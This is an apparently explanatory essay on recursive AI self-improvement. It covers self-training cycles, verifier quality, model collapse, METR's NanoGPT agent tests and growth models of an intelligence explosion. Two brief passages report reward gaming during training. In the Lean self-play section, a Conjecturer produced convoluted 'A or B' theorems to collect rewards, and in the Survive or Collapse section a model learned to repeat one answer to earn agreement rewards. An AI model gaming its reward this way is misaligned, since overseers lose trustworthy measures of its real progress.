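Suppose a model writes eight answers to each of 100 problems. About 160 of the 800 answers are right, and they cover about 83 of the problems. Training on the right answers can teach the model to do in one try what used to take up to eight. Its score could then rise from 20 per cent to as much as 83 per cent without the model solving any problem it couldn't already solve within eight tries.

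Real problems differ in difficulty, which lowers this limit. If the model has a 40 per cent chance of solving each of 50 problems and no chance on another 50, eight tries at each will solve only about 49 of the 100. If it always solves the same 20 and never the other 80, more tries won't solve any more problems.

Problems that the model never solves produce no training examples, so the cycle can help with them only indirectly: practice on one problem may teach a step that makes another solvable in the next round. How often this happens largely determines how long the cycle keeps going. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites earlier work that describes self-improvement as "sharpening", in which a model becomes more likely to give answers it already favoured. The paper adds that once the data contain nothing more for the model to learn, further training amounts to the model copying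 itself.

### AlphaZero, where the rules are the judge

AlphaZero had a perfect verifier and a reliable way to improve on its own first guess. Its neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability p for each move and a forecast v of the result. Before each move in a training game, the program explores 800 continuations. It mostly follows moves that the network rates highly, but also tries ones it has explored less. The share of the search that goes to each move, π, is a better guide than p because the program has looked ahead. At the end of the game, the rules determine the result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

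Training adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π · ln p

where the sum runs over the possible moves. The first term is large when the forecast was wrong, and the second is large when the network gave little probability to moves that the search preferred. The network therefore learns to guess what the search would have found. The next search starts from better guesses and looks ahead more effectively.

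Silver and colleagues measured how much search added to AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 predecessor of AlphaZero that played only Go. The trained network was rated 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it, a gap at which the weaker player would almost never win. The network therefore still had something to learn from the search at the end of training. Even so, AlphaZero's progress in chess tapered off. It overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after about four hours of training and gained little in the remaining five.

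Few other activities have a simulator this exact and a result this hard to dispute. Language models usually have to make do with less.

### Language models that train on their own work

*STaR*, or Self-Taught Reasoner (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), was an early method for training a language model on its own reasoning. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, wrote out its reasoning on multiple-choice questions, and STaR kept the reasoning that led to the right answer. When the model got a question wrong, it received the correct answer as a hint and wrote an argument for it, so failed questions also produced training examples. Each round retrained the original model on the new collection, until the score stopped rising.

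On a test of common sense, GPT-J scored 36.6 per cent with only a few worked examples to imitate, and 72.5 per cent after STaR. Ordinary training on the answers alone brought it to 60 per cent, so learning from its own reasoning added about 12 points. People had supplied the questions and the correct answers. Because STaR checks only the final answer, it can also train the model on bad reasoning that reaches the right answer by luck. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) describes such methods as reaching a limit once the original data are exhausted.

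*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) describes SEAL, a method in which a model learns to write better training material. The model reads a passage, writes notes on what follows from it, and trains on the notes. It then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. If its score improves, reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write similar notes.

A 7-billion-parameter model answered 32.7 per cent of the questions before this training, and 33.5 per cent after training on the passages alone. Training on both the passages and its own notes raised this to 39.7 per cent. After two rounds of learning to write better notes, it reached 47.0 per cent, slightly more than the 46.3 per cent it reached with notes written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. Later rounds added little. The model also tended to forget earlier passages as it learned new ones,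 which would be a serious problem in a long cycle.

### Models that set their own problems

STaR runs out of problems, but a model can also write new ones. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had one language model act as both proposer and solver of programming puzzles. Each puzzle combines a program, an input and an output, and the solver has to work out one of the three from the others. Python runs the program to find the true output, and the proposer's reward is

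1 − the solver's success rate

unless the solver always succeeds or always fails, in which case the reward is zero. This favours puzzles that are hard but still possible. The only example the researchers supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged.

Average scores on standard coding and mathematics tests rose by 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 for one with 7 billion, and 13.2 for one with 14 billion. The 7-billion-parameter model beat comparable models that had trained on thousands of human-chosen problems. On tasks like those in training, the smallest model levelled off, while the other two were still improving after 200 training steps. The gains depended heavily on the starting model. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, gained only 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 when it trained on human-chosen problems.

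*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu et al., 2025) removes the outside checker as well. It starts with two copies of the same model, a Challenger and a Solver, which take turns training. The Challenger writes mathematics questions, and the Solver answers each one ten times. Training treats the most common answer as correct. R-Zero keeps a question only if between three and seven of the ten answers match the most common one, because more agreement suggests the question is too easy and less suggests it is too hard or badly written.

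The table gives the average mathematics score of a 4-billion-parameter model and the share of labels that a separate AI model judged correct. In the last two columns, a single model played both roles.

| Round | Score, two models | Correct labels | Score, one model | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 42.6 | – | 42.6 | – |
| 1 | 48.1 | 71% | 47.3 | 63% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56% | 47.0 | 47% |
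| 3 | 49.1 | 49% | 45.6 | 33% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42% | 43.9 | 34% |

Most of the gain came in the first round, and the fourth round reversed about two fifths of it. With a single model, performance began to decline in the second round. VentureBeat's *Forget data labeling* reports that Chengsong Huang, the lead author, called the system a proof of concept and acknowledged that keeping such a cycle stable is a fundamental problem.

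Wrong labels alone do not explain the decline. A 0.6-billion-parameter model began to decline after the first round, when 71 per cent of its labels were right, while the 4-billion model was still improving when only 49 per cent of its labels were right. Huang and colleagues suspect that training a model only on data it generated itself also reduces variety. *R-Diverse* (2026) points out that a Challenger's questions can seem varied when they differ in wording but require the same reasoning skills, or when the Challenger returns to old types of question in later rounds.

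In both studies, larger models kept improving for longer. If this holds more widely, a plateau measured in a small model would understate how much a large one can improve. The experiments covered only models with up to 14 billion parameters.

### Why the verifier has to be better than the generator

Checking a completed sudoku is much easier than solving one. The generation-verification gap is this kind of difference between how well a system recognises right answers and how well it produces them. Let p be the share of the model's answers that are right, a the chance that the verifier accepts a right answer, and b the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Then

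share of accepted answers that are right = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

Suppose the model gets 20 per cent of its answers right (p = 0.2), and the verifier accepts 90 per cent of right answers (a = 0.9) and 10 per cent of wrong ones (b = 0.1). About 69 per cent of the accepted answers are then right, so the model trains on much better work than it usually produces. If the verifier accepts wrong answers as readily as right ones (a = b), the share of accepted answers that are right is still p, and the cycle stops improving the model.

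The same verifier also becomes less useful on harder problems. If p falls to 0.02, only 16 per cent of the accepted answers are right, even though a and b have not changed. R-Zero's labels similarly got worse as its questions got harder. A proof checker that never accepts a wrong proof (b = 0) avoids this problem, however rare right answers are.

When a model judges its own answers, the misunderstanding that caused a mistake can also keep the model from noticing it. Majority voting has the same weakness, since if the model makes the same error in most of its tries, that error wins the vote. Even so, a model can sometimes improve by using its own judgments. Chen and colleagues describe Self-Verified Distillation, in which a model filtered its own solutions without access to correct answers or outside tools and still improved in mathematics, science and coding.

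*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested two jobs of a verifier separately: admitting problems to the training data and grading the answers. A model wrote short Python programs and learned to predict their output. The admission check required a program to run and to give the same output twice. The grader either compared answers with the true output or rewarded agreement among 16 answers.

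Accuracy rose from about 14 per cent before training to between 67 and 71 per cent with the admission check on, even when the grader rewarded only agreement. Without the check, it fell below 1 per cent, even when the grader used the true output. The model had started to write programs whose output varied from run to run, so there was often no reliable right answer to learn. When the grader rewarded agreement, the model learned to repeat the same answer whether or not it was correct.

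When the check let through 5 per cent of the faulty programs, the gap in the training records between the model's agreement with itself and its real accuracy jumped from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on new prediction tasks collapsed only when the check let through 40 per cent, so a forecast based on test scores alone would have missed the early warning. Even with a strict check, progress levelled off because the model ran out of new kinds of problem to write.

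A correct verifier also doesn't guarantee steady progress. Chen and colleagues cite a study of reinforcement learning for code in which the success rate rose and then collapsed within a single run, sometimes almost to zero, even though a reliable automatic check provided the reward.

### A cycle that lasted 200 rounds

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, kept a cycle going much longer. Their system tries to prove theorems in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. For each unsolved theorem, a Conjecturer writes an easier related one, and a Solver attempts both. A third model, the Guide, scores how relevant and clearly stated the easier theorem is. All three start from the same 7-billion-parameter model.

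Without the Guide, the Conjecturer learned to earn rewards with problems that did little to help the Solver. Eventually, more than 80 per cent of its theorems were long, convoluted statements with conclusions of the form "A or B". With an untrained Conjecturer, the Solver soon learned all it could from the problems.

The full system needed fewer than 80 rounds to pass the level where ordinary reinforcement learning would eventually stop improving, according to a fitted curve. After 200 rounds, the small model had solved more of the 3,323 target theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model from the same family.

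This comparison favours the small model, which had practised on those theorems and made about 6.3 million attempts in total, while the large model had four attempts at each. The experiment is still good evidence that a cycle can get past the early plateau when it has a reliable verifier and a supply of useful problems. The researchers also helped by reading the generated problems during a long trial run and revising the Guide's instructions to penalise the flaws they found.

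### Training environments built by AI

Companies increasingly train models in reinforcement learning environments, such as a working copy of a shopping website with a program that scores the model's actions. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including these environments.

Several systems from 2026 have models create parts of the training environment. In *MM-Zero* (2026), one model invents a visual scene and a question, a second writes the code that draws the scene, and a third answers the question from the picture. *Dr. Zero* (2026) uses questions written by another model to train search agents, and reports that these agents match or exceed those trained on human-made examples. Both systems extend model-generated problems beyond mathematics and code.

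Writing a reliable scorer may be harder than writing the task. Chen and colleagues note that when a model writes tests for its own code, a faulty program and its test can share the same mistake. If this happened in an AI-built environment, training would reward the mistake. It is difficult to tell how much such environments already contribute at frontier companies.

### Model collapse

A model that learns from another model's output also inherits its errors and omissions. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trained a series of small language models, each on text written by the one before. Rare kinds of text disappeared first, because a finite sample contains few or no examples of them for the next model to learn from. Errors then built up, and by the ninth generation a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits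 with tails of different colours. The decline was minor when each generation's training data included a tenth of the original human text.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers would not normally throw away their old data. They compared replacing the data in every round with adding the new data to the old. In a simple statistical model, where E is the error after training on real data alone, the expected error after n rounds is

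n · E if new data replace the old

(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) · E if new data join the old

After ten rounds, the error is ten times as large as after the first if each new batch of data replaces the old, but only 1.55 times as large if the batches accumulate. With accumulation, it never exceeds about 1.64 times the first-round error. The tenth batch, for example, is only a tenth of the accumulated data, so its random errors move the model only a tenth as far. Experiments with small language models and with generators of images and molecules followed the same pattern.

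When data accumulates, each round has more to train on and so takes more compute. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested a compromise in *Collapse or Thrive?*, training every generation on a fixed-size sample of the accumulated data. Performance declined slowly, without the rapid collapse seen when each generation's data replaced all earlier data.

None of these experiments used a verifier to remove bad examples, so they provide little evidence about cycles like Absolute Zero. They also show only how to keep a model from getting worse. In the simple model, adding unfiltered output to real data keeps the error bounded but never brings it below its starting value. Chen and colleagues conclude from more recent work that completely closed cycles do degrade, but that no practical system has to be closed in this way. Nobody has established how much real data or outside checking is enough.

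### Is most algorithmic progress really data progress?

Forecasters often credit better algorithms with any progress that extra compute does not explain. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that much of this progress comes from better data. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. He attributes nearly all of the difference to Qwen3's training set, which is larger and much closer to benchmark tasks. He makes an exception for reinforcement learning with checkable answers, but notes that it also depends heavily on data.

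Millidge admits he has no detailed evidence and calls the argument "just vibes". He suggests testing it by training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, describes a small experiment of this kind. In that experiment, improvements in public data between 2019 and 2025 made training 12 times as efficient, while improvements in model design made it 3.7 times as efficient.

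The measured joint gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, which is less than the 44-fold gain that multiplying these two figures would give. The models were much smaller than frontier models, and small models may benefit more from carefully filtered text. Many improvements in model design matter mainly because they make very large training runs possible, and a small experiment cannot measure that benefit.

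Epoch AI considers another explanation, which is that some algorithms give larger efficiency gains at greater scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found. In one of their experiments, the transformer, the standard architecture of today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at a small scale and 26 times as efficient with 30 times the compute. Some of the apparent progress from new algorithms could therefore come from a few old ones whose advantage grows in larger runs. Epoch AI thinks that data and scale both matter, but is not sure that either explains the full gain. Fogelson, one of Gundlach's co-authors, has said that their study does not claim that data must account for the rest.

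Even if Millidge is right, most data progress so far may not have come from models teaching themselves. The small experiment left out synthetic data, and its gains came mostly from collecting and filtering human text. Millidge stresses that companies pay experts large sums to write questions and examples, and he expects human-level AI somewhat later because so much human work is needed.

Some of the largest compute savings also come from distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with about 3 per cent of the teacher's training compute. Distillation helps weaker models catch up, but a frontier model has no stronger teacher, so it needs search, a verifier or outside data to find answers better than its own.

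Self-made data can also appear to take less compute than they do, because algorithmic efficiency, A, counts the compute used in the training run but not the compute used to produce the data. AlphaZero used about 5,000 chips to play its training games and far fewer to train the network, so leaving out the games would omit most of the compute.

AI could still speed up improvements in training data without writing any of it. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* cites Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements came from choices that automated researchers could test by training small models on different collections of text.

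## Which of these gains have been fitted to curves?

Most of the self-training cycles in the last section slowed after a few rounds, and a fitted curve might have predicted at which round. *Evidence on recursive self-improvement from current ML*, a forum post written when the Chinchilla scaling law was still new, asked readers for scaling laws of this kind for self-improving language models and for automated architecture search. Its author knew of no work on the gain per round and guessed, with 65 per cent confidence, that the gain would generally shrink from one round to the next.

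Researchers have since fitted curves to several routes, one at a time. Most of these curves relate a gain to money, compute or agents supplied from outside, so they can help a company estimate what a larger budget would buy. But most of the experiments ended before any gain was used to build a better AI researcher, so few of the curves describe recursion.

### What a one per cent speed-up costs people

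An agent's speed-up is hard to judge without knowing what people would have achieved for the same money. METR (2026) therefore proposed the expenditure horizon, the budget at which people and an agent make equal progress on an optimisation problem. The agent makes more progress than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. Finding the horizon requires two curves of progress against dollars spent, one for people and one for the agent.

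METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model (124 million parameters) to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight GPUs. Contestants improve one shared program. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

Nobody had logged the hours behind these records, so METR estimated them. Two prolific contributors thought that six of their records, worth 9.8 per cent in total, had taken 142 hours, or about 14 hours per 1 per cent. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind each record from its code and discussion. Claude's estimates averaged 10 hours per 1 per cent, but they were too low for those six records compared with the contributors' recollections. For one, it estimated 7 hours where the contributor remembered 40. METR therefore scaled Claude's estimates up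 by a factor of 1.58, which gives 16 hours per 1 per cent, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, and rounded this to $2,500. Because the factor was calibrated on only six records, it could plausibly lie between 1.07 and 2.62. That uncertainty alone would put the cost per 1 per cent between about $1,600 and $3,900.

If x is the money spent on labour since record 19, a constant price of $2,500 per 1 per cent means that

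training speed = starting speed × e^(x / 250,000)

The data run from record 19, in January 2025, to record 82. Over that range, people put in about $200,000 of labour and cut training time by 57 per cent. Earlier records cost only about $200 of labour for each 1 per cent cut in training time, because contributors were mostly importing techniques that others had already paid to develop. METR did not hold back any records to test the curve.

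A constant price is surprising, since improvements usually get harder to find. A standard model of research makes the growth rate of efficiency proportional to

R / A^β

where R is research effort, A is efficiency and β measures how quickly the work gets harder. The speed of NanoGPT training roughly doubled while the price of 1 per cent stayed about the same, so β was close to zero. METR calls its evidence on this point very weak and doubts that the price would stay constant over a wider range.

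Extrapolating the exponential formula gives good reason for that doubt. Total spending since the contest began is about $250,000. If another $2.25 million raised it tenfold, the formula predicts that training would become about 8,000 times as fast. A run would drop from about 85 seconds to a hundredth of a second, which is absurd. METR thinks a power law is more likely over a wide range. A power law through the same two endpoints, where speed rises 2.3-fold as total spending goes from $50,000 to $250,000, predicts only a 3.3-fold gain, or a run of about 25 seconds. The exponential is clearly the wrong curve to extend, although it fits the steady price better within the data.

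Each record builds on the previous record's code, but the improvement the curve describes is not recursive, because the tiny model that the code trains does none of the research.

### What agents achieved with $10,000

METR next gave six AI models the code of record 78, from March 2026, whose training run took 85.56 seconds. Each model could spend up to $10,000 over five days and had constant access to 32 GPUs. To rule out lucky timings, METR re-ran every claimed improvement more than 40 times. The re-runs showed no meaningful progress by GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.1, while the other four models had expenditure horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5 per cent faster and GPT-5.5 about 1 per cent, gains equivalent to one or two typical human contributions.

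The contest's maintainer estimated that the changes he would have accepted accounted for about 60 per cent of the speed-up from Opus 4.8 and 50 per cent of that from GPT-5.5. He rejected one change as too brittle because it kept training past the planned end and stopped as soon as the loss reached the target. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, mostly different combinations of a few settings. The maintainer's favourite of its ideas was a faster way to load the training text, which the agent found by timing the steps of its own runs.

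Some features of the test put the agents at a disadvantage. Experiments used 70 to 90 per cent of most agents' budgets, and METR thinks a better set-up would have wasted less. The price of human work leaves out computing, although each of the two contributors had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on it across all their records. Record 78 already contained some AI-generated changes, so other agents may already have found some of the easiest savings. METR had earlier tried starting from record 12, but the models seemed to remember later records from their training data.

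The result also depends on how much human work costs. If people needed $10,000 for each 1 per cent, the horizon of Opus 4.8 would rise from $3,300 to $14,400, and if they needed $1,000, it would fall to $120. The ranking of the two best models changes little. The test doesn't cover people working with agents, which may be where AI helps most.

No model changed during its run, so the agents' curves don't show recursive improvement either. But if METR repeated the test with each new generation of models, the rise in speed-up per dollar would indicate how strongly capability affects the rate of discovery, which is one of the elasticities in the loop gain. Six models on one problem are too few to estimate this elasticity, especially since two of them made no real progress.

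### Why a second run finds less than the first

If an agent beats people on a budget of $1,000, a company might expect to get twice the gain by running it twice. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain why this fails. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, and an agent can reach only a share λ near the bottom. The share of apples still on the tree is

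λ · e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ) · e^(−r_H·x_H)

where x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds the apples within reach. The first term is the low apples, which both can pick, and the second is the high ones, which only people can.

Suppose the agent can reach only the low apples, which are 30 per cent of the total. It finds about 5 per cent of the remaining low apples for each $1,000 spent on it, while people find about 1 per cent of all the remaining apples for each $1,000 spent on them.

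| Spending | Found by the agent alone | Found by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 11.8% | 9.5% |
| $23,000 | 20.5% | 20.5% |
| $46,000 | 27.0% | 36.9% |
| $100,000 | 29.8% | 63.2% |

The expenditure horizon in this example is $23,000. A second $23,000 raises the agent's total by 6.5 points, compared with 16.4 for people. A company would do better to switch to people after about $11,000, well before the horizon, because beyond that point an extra dollar yields more apples when spent on human work.

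In this model, each generation of agents produces a single jump in progress, whereas in many models of AI research, better AI permanently raises the rate of progress. Once the company goes back to people, they make the same proportional progress per dollar as before, but from a better starting point. The next generation of agents can make further progress, which produces another jump. Cunningham and Shetty expect the overall record to look smoother, partly because companies release models often and partly because people's discoveries lead to new ones for agents, which the model leaves out.

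The model also creates a problem for any law that tracks progress by a single number, such as algorithmic efficiency, A. Two training programs can be equally efficient even if people optimised one and agents the other. An agent would find many easy improvements left in the first but very few in the second, so the same value of A would need two different forecasts. The model further implies that an agent's elasticity falls as it works, whereas a power law assumes constant elasticity.

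Cunningham and Shetty add recursion by letting the apples picked so far determine how high the next generation of agents can reach. With human effort held fixed, progress sustains itself only if

apples per unit of height × extra height per apple > 1

For example, suppose that picking 1% of a tree's apples extends the picker's reach by 1% of the tree's height. If half of the apples hang in the lowest third, their density there is 1.5 times the tree's average, so improvement accelerates, with each gain in reach 1.5 times the one before. Above that, the density is 0.75 times the average and improvement slows, with each gain three quarters of the previous one.

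This is a theory, and nobody has fitted the recursive version to data, but the basic shape matches several observations. In RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents progress faster than people at first and then fall behind, and most of the agents' curves on NanoGPT rise early and flatten. Estimates of the jump's size are rough. The same note gives two figures for what agents could add in March 2026, about a week of professional work in one place and about a month in another.

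METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for wider effects in public records of discoveries. Discovery of software security flaws had accelerated sharply and discovery of mathematical results somewhat, but discovery of optimisations had not accelerated dramatically. That would fit a series of small jumps, though companies may be keeping some discoveries to themselves.

### The claimed law of scientific discovery

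In *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, Liu, Nan and colleagues (2025) claimed to have established "the first empirical scaling law for scientific discovery itself". Like ASI-Evolve, their system, ASI-ARCH, comes from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and looked for alternatives to standard attention that need less computation. One agent proposes a design and writes the code, a second trains a small model with it and repairs any errors, and a third analyses the results and writes notes for later proposals. Promising designs are then tested in larger models.

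In 1,773 experiments over 20,000 GPU-hours, the system found 106 designs that Liu and colleagues describe as state of the art. They plotted the number found so far against the computing hours used, and the points lay close to a straight line:

designs found = 0.0053 × GPU-hours

or about one every 190 hours. For ten times the budget, the line predicts 1,060 designs.

Critics objected that a straight line from a single search is a local trend, not a law, and that some of the winning designs may have scored well by chance. A more basic problem is that the vertical axis counts successes without measuring their size. Someone who rolls a die repeatedly also gets sixes in proportion to the number of rolls, without getting better at rolling. The line is decent evidence that the search was still finding successes after 20,000 hours, but it does not show how much the best design had improved.

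In a later version of the paper, Liu and colleagues drew general rules from the top 105 designs and applied them to three other families of architecture, whose average benchmark scores rose by 0.14, 0.35 and 2.05 points. At 1.3 billion parameters, five of the finalists processed training text 18 to 32 per cent more slowly than DeltaNet, the human design the search started from. A comparison at equal training time would therefore remove some of their advantage. During the search, a third of each design's score came from a language model's rating of its quality, which critics thought might reward a persuasive description.

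The search did reuse some of its own results, because the agents read notes on earlier experiments. These notes accounted for 44.8 per cent of the influences on the best designs, compared with 38.2 per cent for all designs. But if this learning had made the search steadily more productive, the line should have curved upwards. Either the learning made little difference to the rate of success, or it only made up for good designs becoming scarcer. The search used the same language models throughout, and none of the new architectures was used to build a better one.

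### Data, reinforcement learning and groups of agents

Self-training, by contrast, does feed a model's output back in as training data. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a model's answers improve when the model filters them itself. Relative to the room left for improvement, this generation-verification gap grew with pretraining compute under at least some methods of checking. But people had pretrained each model on that curve separately, and no model's gain provided the compute for the next. When one model repeatedly filtered its own answers and trained on them, the gap nearly closed within a few rounds.

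Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025) modelled those rounds directly, in *Theoretical Modeling of LLM Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*. They assume that a model learns faster the further its ability to judge answers exceeds its ability to produce them. As it learns, the gap shrinks and so does the rate of learning. In simplified form,

score after t rounds = L − (L − S₀) · e^(−kt)

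where S₀ is the starting score, L is the limit and k is the speed of approach. Of all the fitted formulas here, this one comes closest to a recursive improvement scaling law, because it describes a model that trains on its own output and it estimates where the process levels off.

A curve of this form can still predict later rounds badly. Drawn through the first three mathematics scores of R-Zero's two-model version, it levels off at 48.4, but the next round reached 49.1 and the one after fell to 46.5. No choice of constants could have predicted both the rise and the fall, because the formula always moves in one direction, towards its limit.

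Synthetic data can also change an ordinary scaling law. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Tails*, showed that if a model learns from T tokens written by another model, which had itself learned from T₀ tokens of real text, the error behaves roughly like

1 / T^c + 1 / T₀^c

More synthetic text shrinks only the first term. If c is 0.3 and T equals T₀, ten times as much synthetic text lowers the error by a quarter, whereas ten times as much real text would halve it under the ordinary law. The formula describes one step from teacher to student and assumes the text isn't checked for quality.

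The best-tested curve of the group concerns reinforcement learning. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, which introduced a training recipe called ScaleRL, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) fitted an S-shaped formula:

pass rate = R₀ + (M − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the starting pass rate, and M is the ceiling on the pass rate. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training for an 8-billion-parameter model, then trained the model for another 50,000, and the pass rate stayed close to the forecast. This tested the curve on data that wasn't used to fit it, but only up to twice the compute.

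People fixed the recipe before the run began, so the improving model had no influence on how it was trained. Khatri and colleagues also found that some recipes have higher ceilings than others, so M could change if AI invented a better recipe.

Qian, Xie and colleagues (2024) reported that the quality of results rose along an S-shaped curve as they enlarged groups of cooperating language model agents to more than a thousand. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found that the benefit of groups depends heavily on the task. Groups did much better than a single agent on financial analysis that they could split up, but every kind of group did worse on planning that had to proceed step by step. The paper's statistical model correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87 per cent of held-out cases. In both studies people chose the groups, whereas in cooperative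 self-improvement the agents would use what they saved to add members.

### The formulas, and one forecast worked through

The table puts the formulas in a common form. Letters other than the named inputs are constants to fit.

| Source | Input | Output | Formula | Does the gain feed the next round? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, people on NanoGPT | Labour cost x | Training speed | S₀ · e^(x / 250,000) | No |
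| Cunningham and Shetty, agents alone | Spending x | Share of improvements found | λ · (1 − e^(−rx)) | Only in an unfitted extension |
| Liu and colleagues | GPU-hours C | Number of designs | 0.0053 · C | Notes do, models do not |
| Song and colleagues | Pretraining compute C | Relative gap | Rises with C | No |
| Sun and colleagues | Training rounds t | Score | L − (L − S₀) · e^(−kt) | Yes |
| Dohmatob and colleagues | Synthetic text T, real text T₀ | Error | a / T^c + b / T₀^c | One step only |
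| Khatri and colleagues | Reinforcement learning compute C | Pass rate | R₀ + (M − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B) | No |
| Qian and colleagues | Number of agents | Quality of result | S-shaped curve | No |

METR's figures for GPT-5.5 allow a small test of two curve shapes on the same agent. METR calculated the agent's expenditure horizon for three possible prices of human work. At its horizon, the agent has achieved as much as people would have with the same money, so dividing the horizon by the human price of a 1 per cent gain gives a point on the agent's curve.

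| Price of 1% from people | Horizon of GPT-5.5 | Speed-up at that spending |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $2,300 | 0.92% |
| $10,000 | $9,400 | 0.94% |

One candidate is a logarithmic curve, since METR observed that the newer models' gains grew roughly with the logarithm of spending, into the thousands of dollars. The other is the apple-picking curve for an agent working alone. Fitted to the first two points, they are

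speed-up = 0.92 + 0.66 · log₁₀(x / 2,300)

speed-up = 1.00 · (1 − e^(−x / 920))

Both pass through the two points, but they differ in what they predict for the third point and for ten times the middle budget.

| Spending | Logarithmic curve | Apple-picking curve | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9,400 | 1.32% | 1.00% | 0.94% |
| $23,000 | 1.58% | 1.00% | – |

The apple-picking curve comes much closer to the third point, which neither fit had used. But this is only one run, and performance rose in steps as the agent found each improvement, so a single lucky discovery at $9,000 could have made the other curve fit better. If the apple-picking curve is right, a company that raises the budget from $2,300 to $23,000 gains less than a tenth of a percentage point, while people paid the same $23,000 would be expected to gain about 9 per cent. The company would then do better to wait for a model with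 a higher ceiling, but it can't calculate that ceiling from GPT-5.5's three points.

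## What equation describes the whole loop?

The curves in the last section mostly describe how much a given researcher, human or AI, finds for a given budget. An equation for the whole loop also needs a term for how much each finding improves the next researcher. Economists faced a similar problem long before language models, because technology helps people invent more technology while good ideas get harder to find.

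### How research gets harder

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model of growth that is now the usual starting point. Applied to AI, with A for algorithmic efficiency, R for research effort and suitable units, it is

dA/dt = R^λ · A^(1−β)

The left side is the speed at which efficiency rises. The exponent λ is the return to effort. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed of discovery. Jones assumed λ is at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.8, doubling the effort increases the speed of discovery by 74 per cent.

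The exponent β measures how fast research gets harder, which is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

growth rate of A = R^λ / A^β

If β is 1 and effort stays fixed, every doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate. A team that needed 6 months for the first doubling would need 12 for the second and 24 for the third. Solomonoff's 1985 model amounts to setting λ to 1 and β to 0.

Progress can still be steady if research effort keeps growing. When R grows at the rate g_R and A at the rate g_A, more effort pushes the growth rate up by λ · g_R and harder research pulls it down by β · g_A. The two cancel when

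g_A / g_R = λ / β

This ratio is the return to research. If it is 0.5, efficiency doubles each time effort quadruples. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a forecaster can therefore estimate the return from two growth rates, without knowing λ or β separately. This method works only while progress is steady, so it would become unreliable once a loop began to accelerate.

### When AI supplies the effort

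Suppose now that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes the usual next step. If AI becomes twice as efficient to run, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to A. Substituting A for R gives

dA/dt = A^(1+λ−β)

A one per cent gain in efficiency now speeds up discovery by λ per cent through extra effort, while harder research lowers the growth rate by β per cent. There are three possible outcomes:

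- if λ is less than β, the growth rate keeps falling and progress fades;
- if they are equal, growth is exponential;
- if λ is greater than β, growth accelerates along a hyperbola and reaches infinity on a definite date.

Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows these times when β is 1 and the first doubling takes 6 months. Each cell gives the length of one doubling in months, with the total so far in brackets.

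| Doubling | Efficiency reached | λ = 0.8 | λ = 1.0 | λ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 times | 6.0 (6) | 6.0 (6) | 6.0 (6) |
| 5th | 32 times | 10.4 (40) | 6.0 (30) | 3.4 (23) |
| 10th | 1,024 times | 20.9 (121) | 6.0 (60) | 1.7 (35) |
| 20th | about 1 million times | 83.6 (605) | 6.0 (120) | 0.4 (43) |

With λ at 1.2, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last, so infinitely many would fit into about 46 months. With λ at 0.8, each doubling takes longer than the last, and the tenth takes about 21 months. Even so, AI becomes a thousand times as efficient in ten years.

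A λ of 1.2 exceeds Jones's limit of 1, but the doubling times depend only on the difference between the exponents, so setting λ to 0.8 and β to 0.6 would give the same ones.

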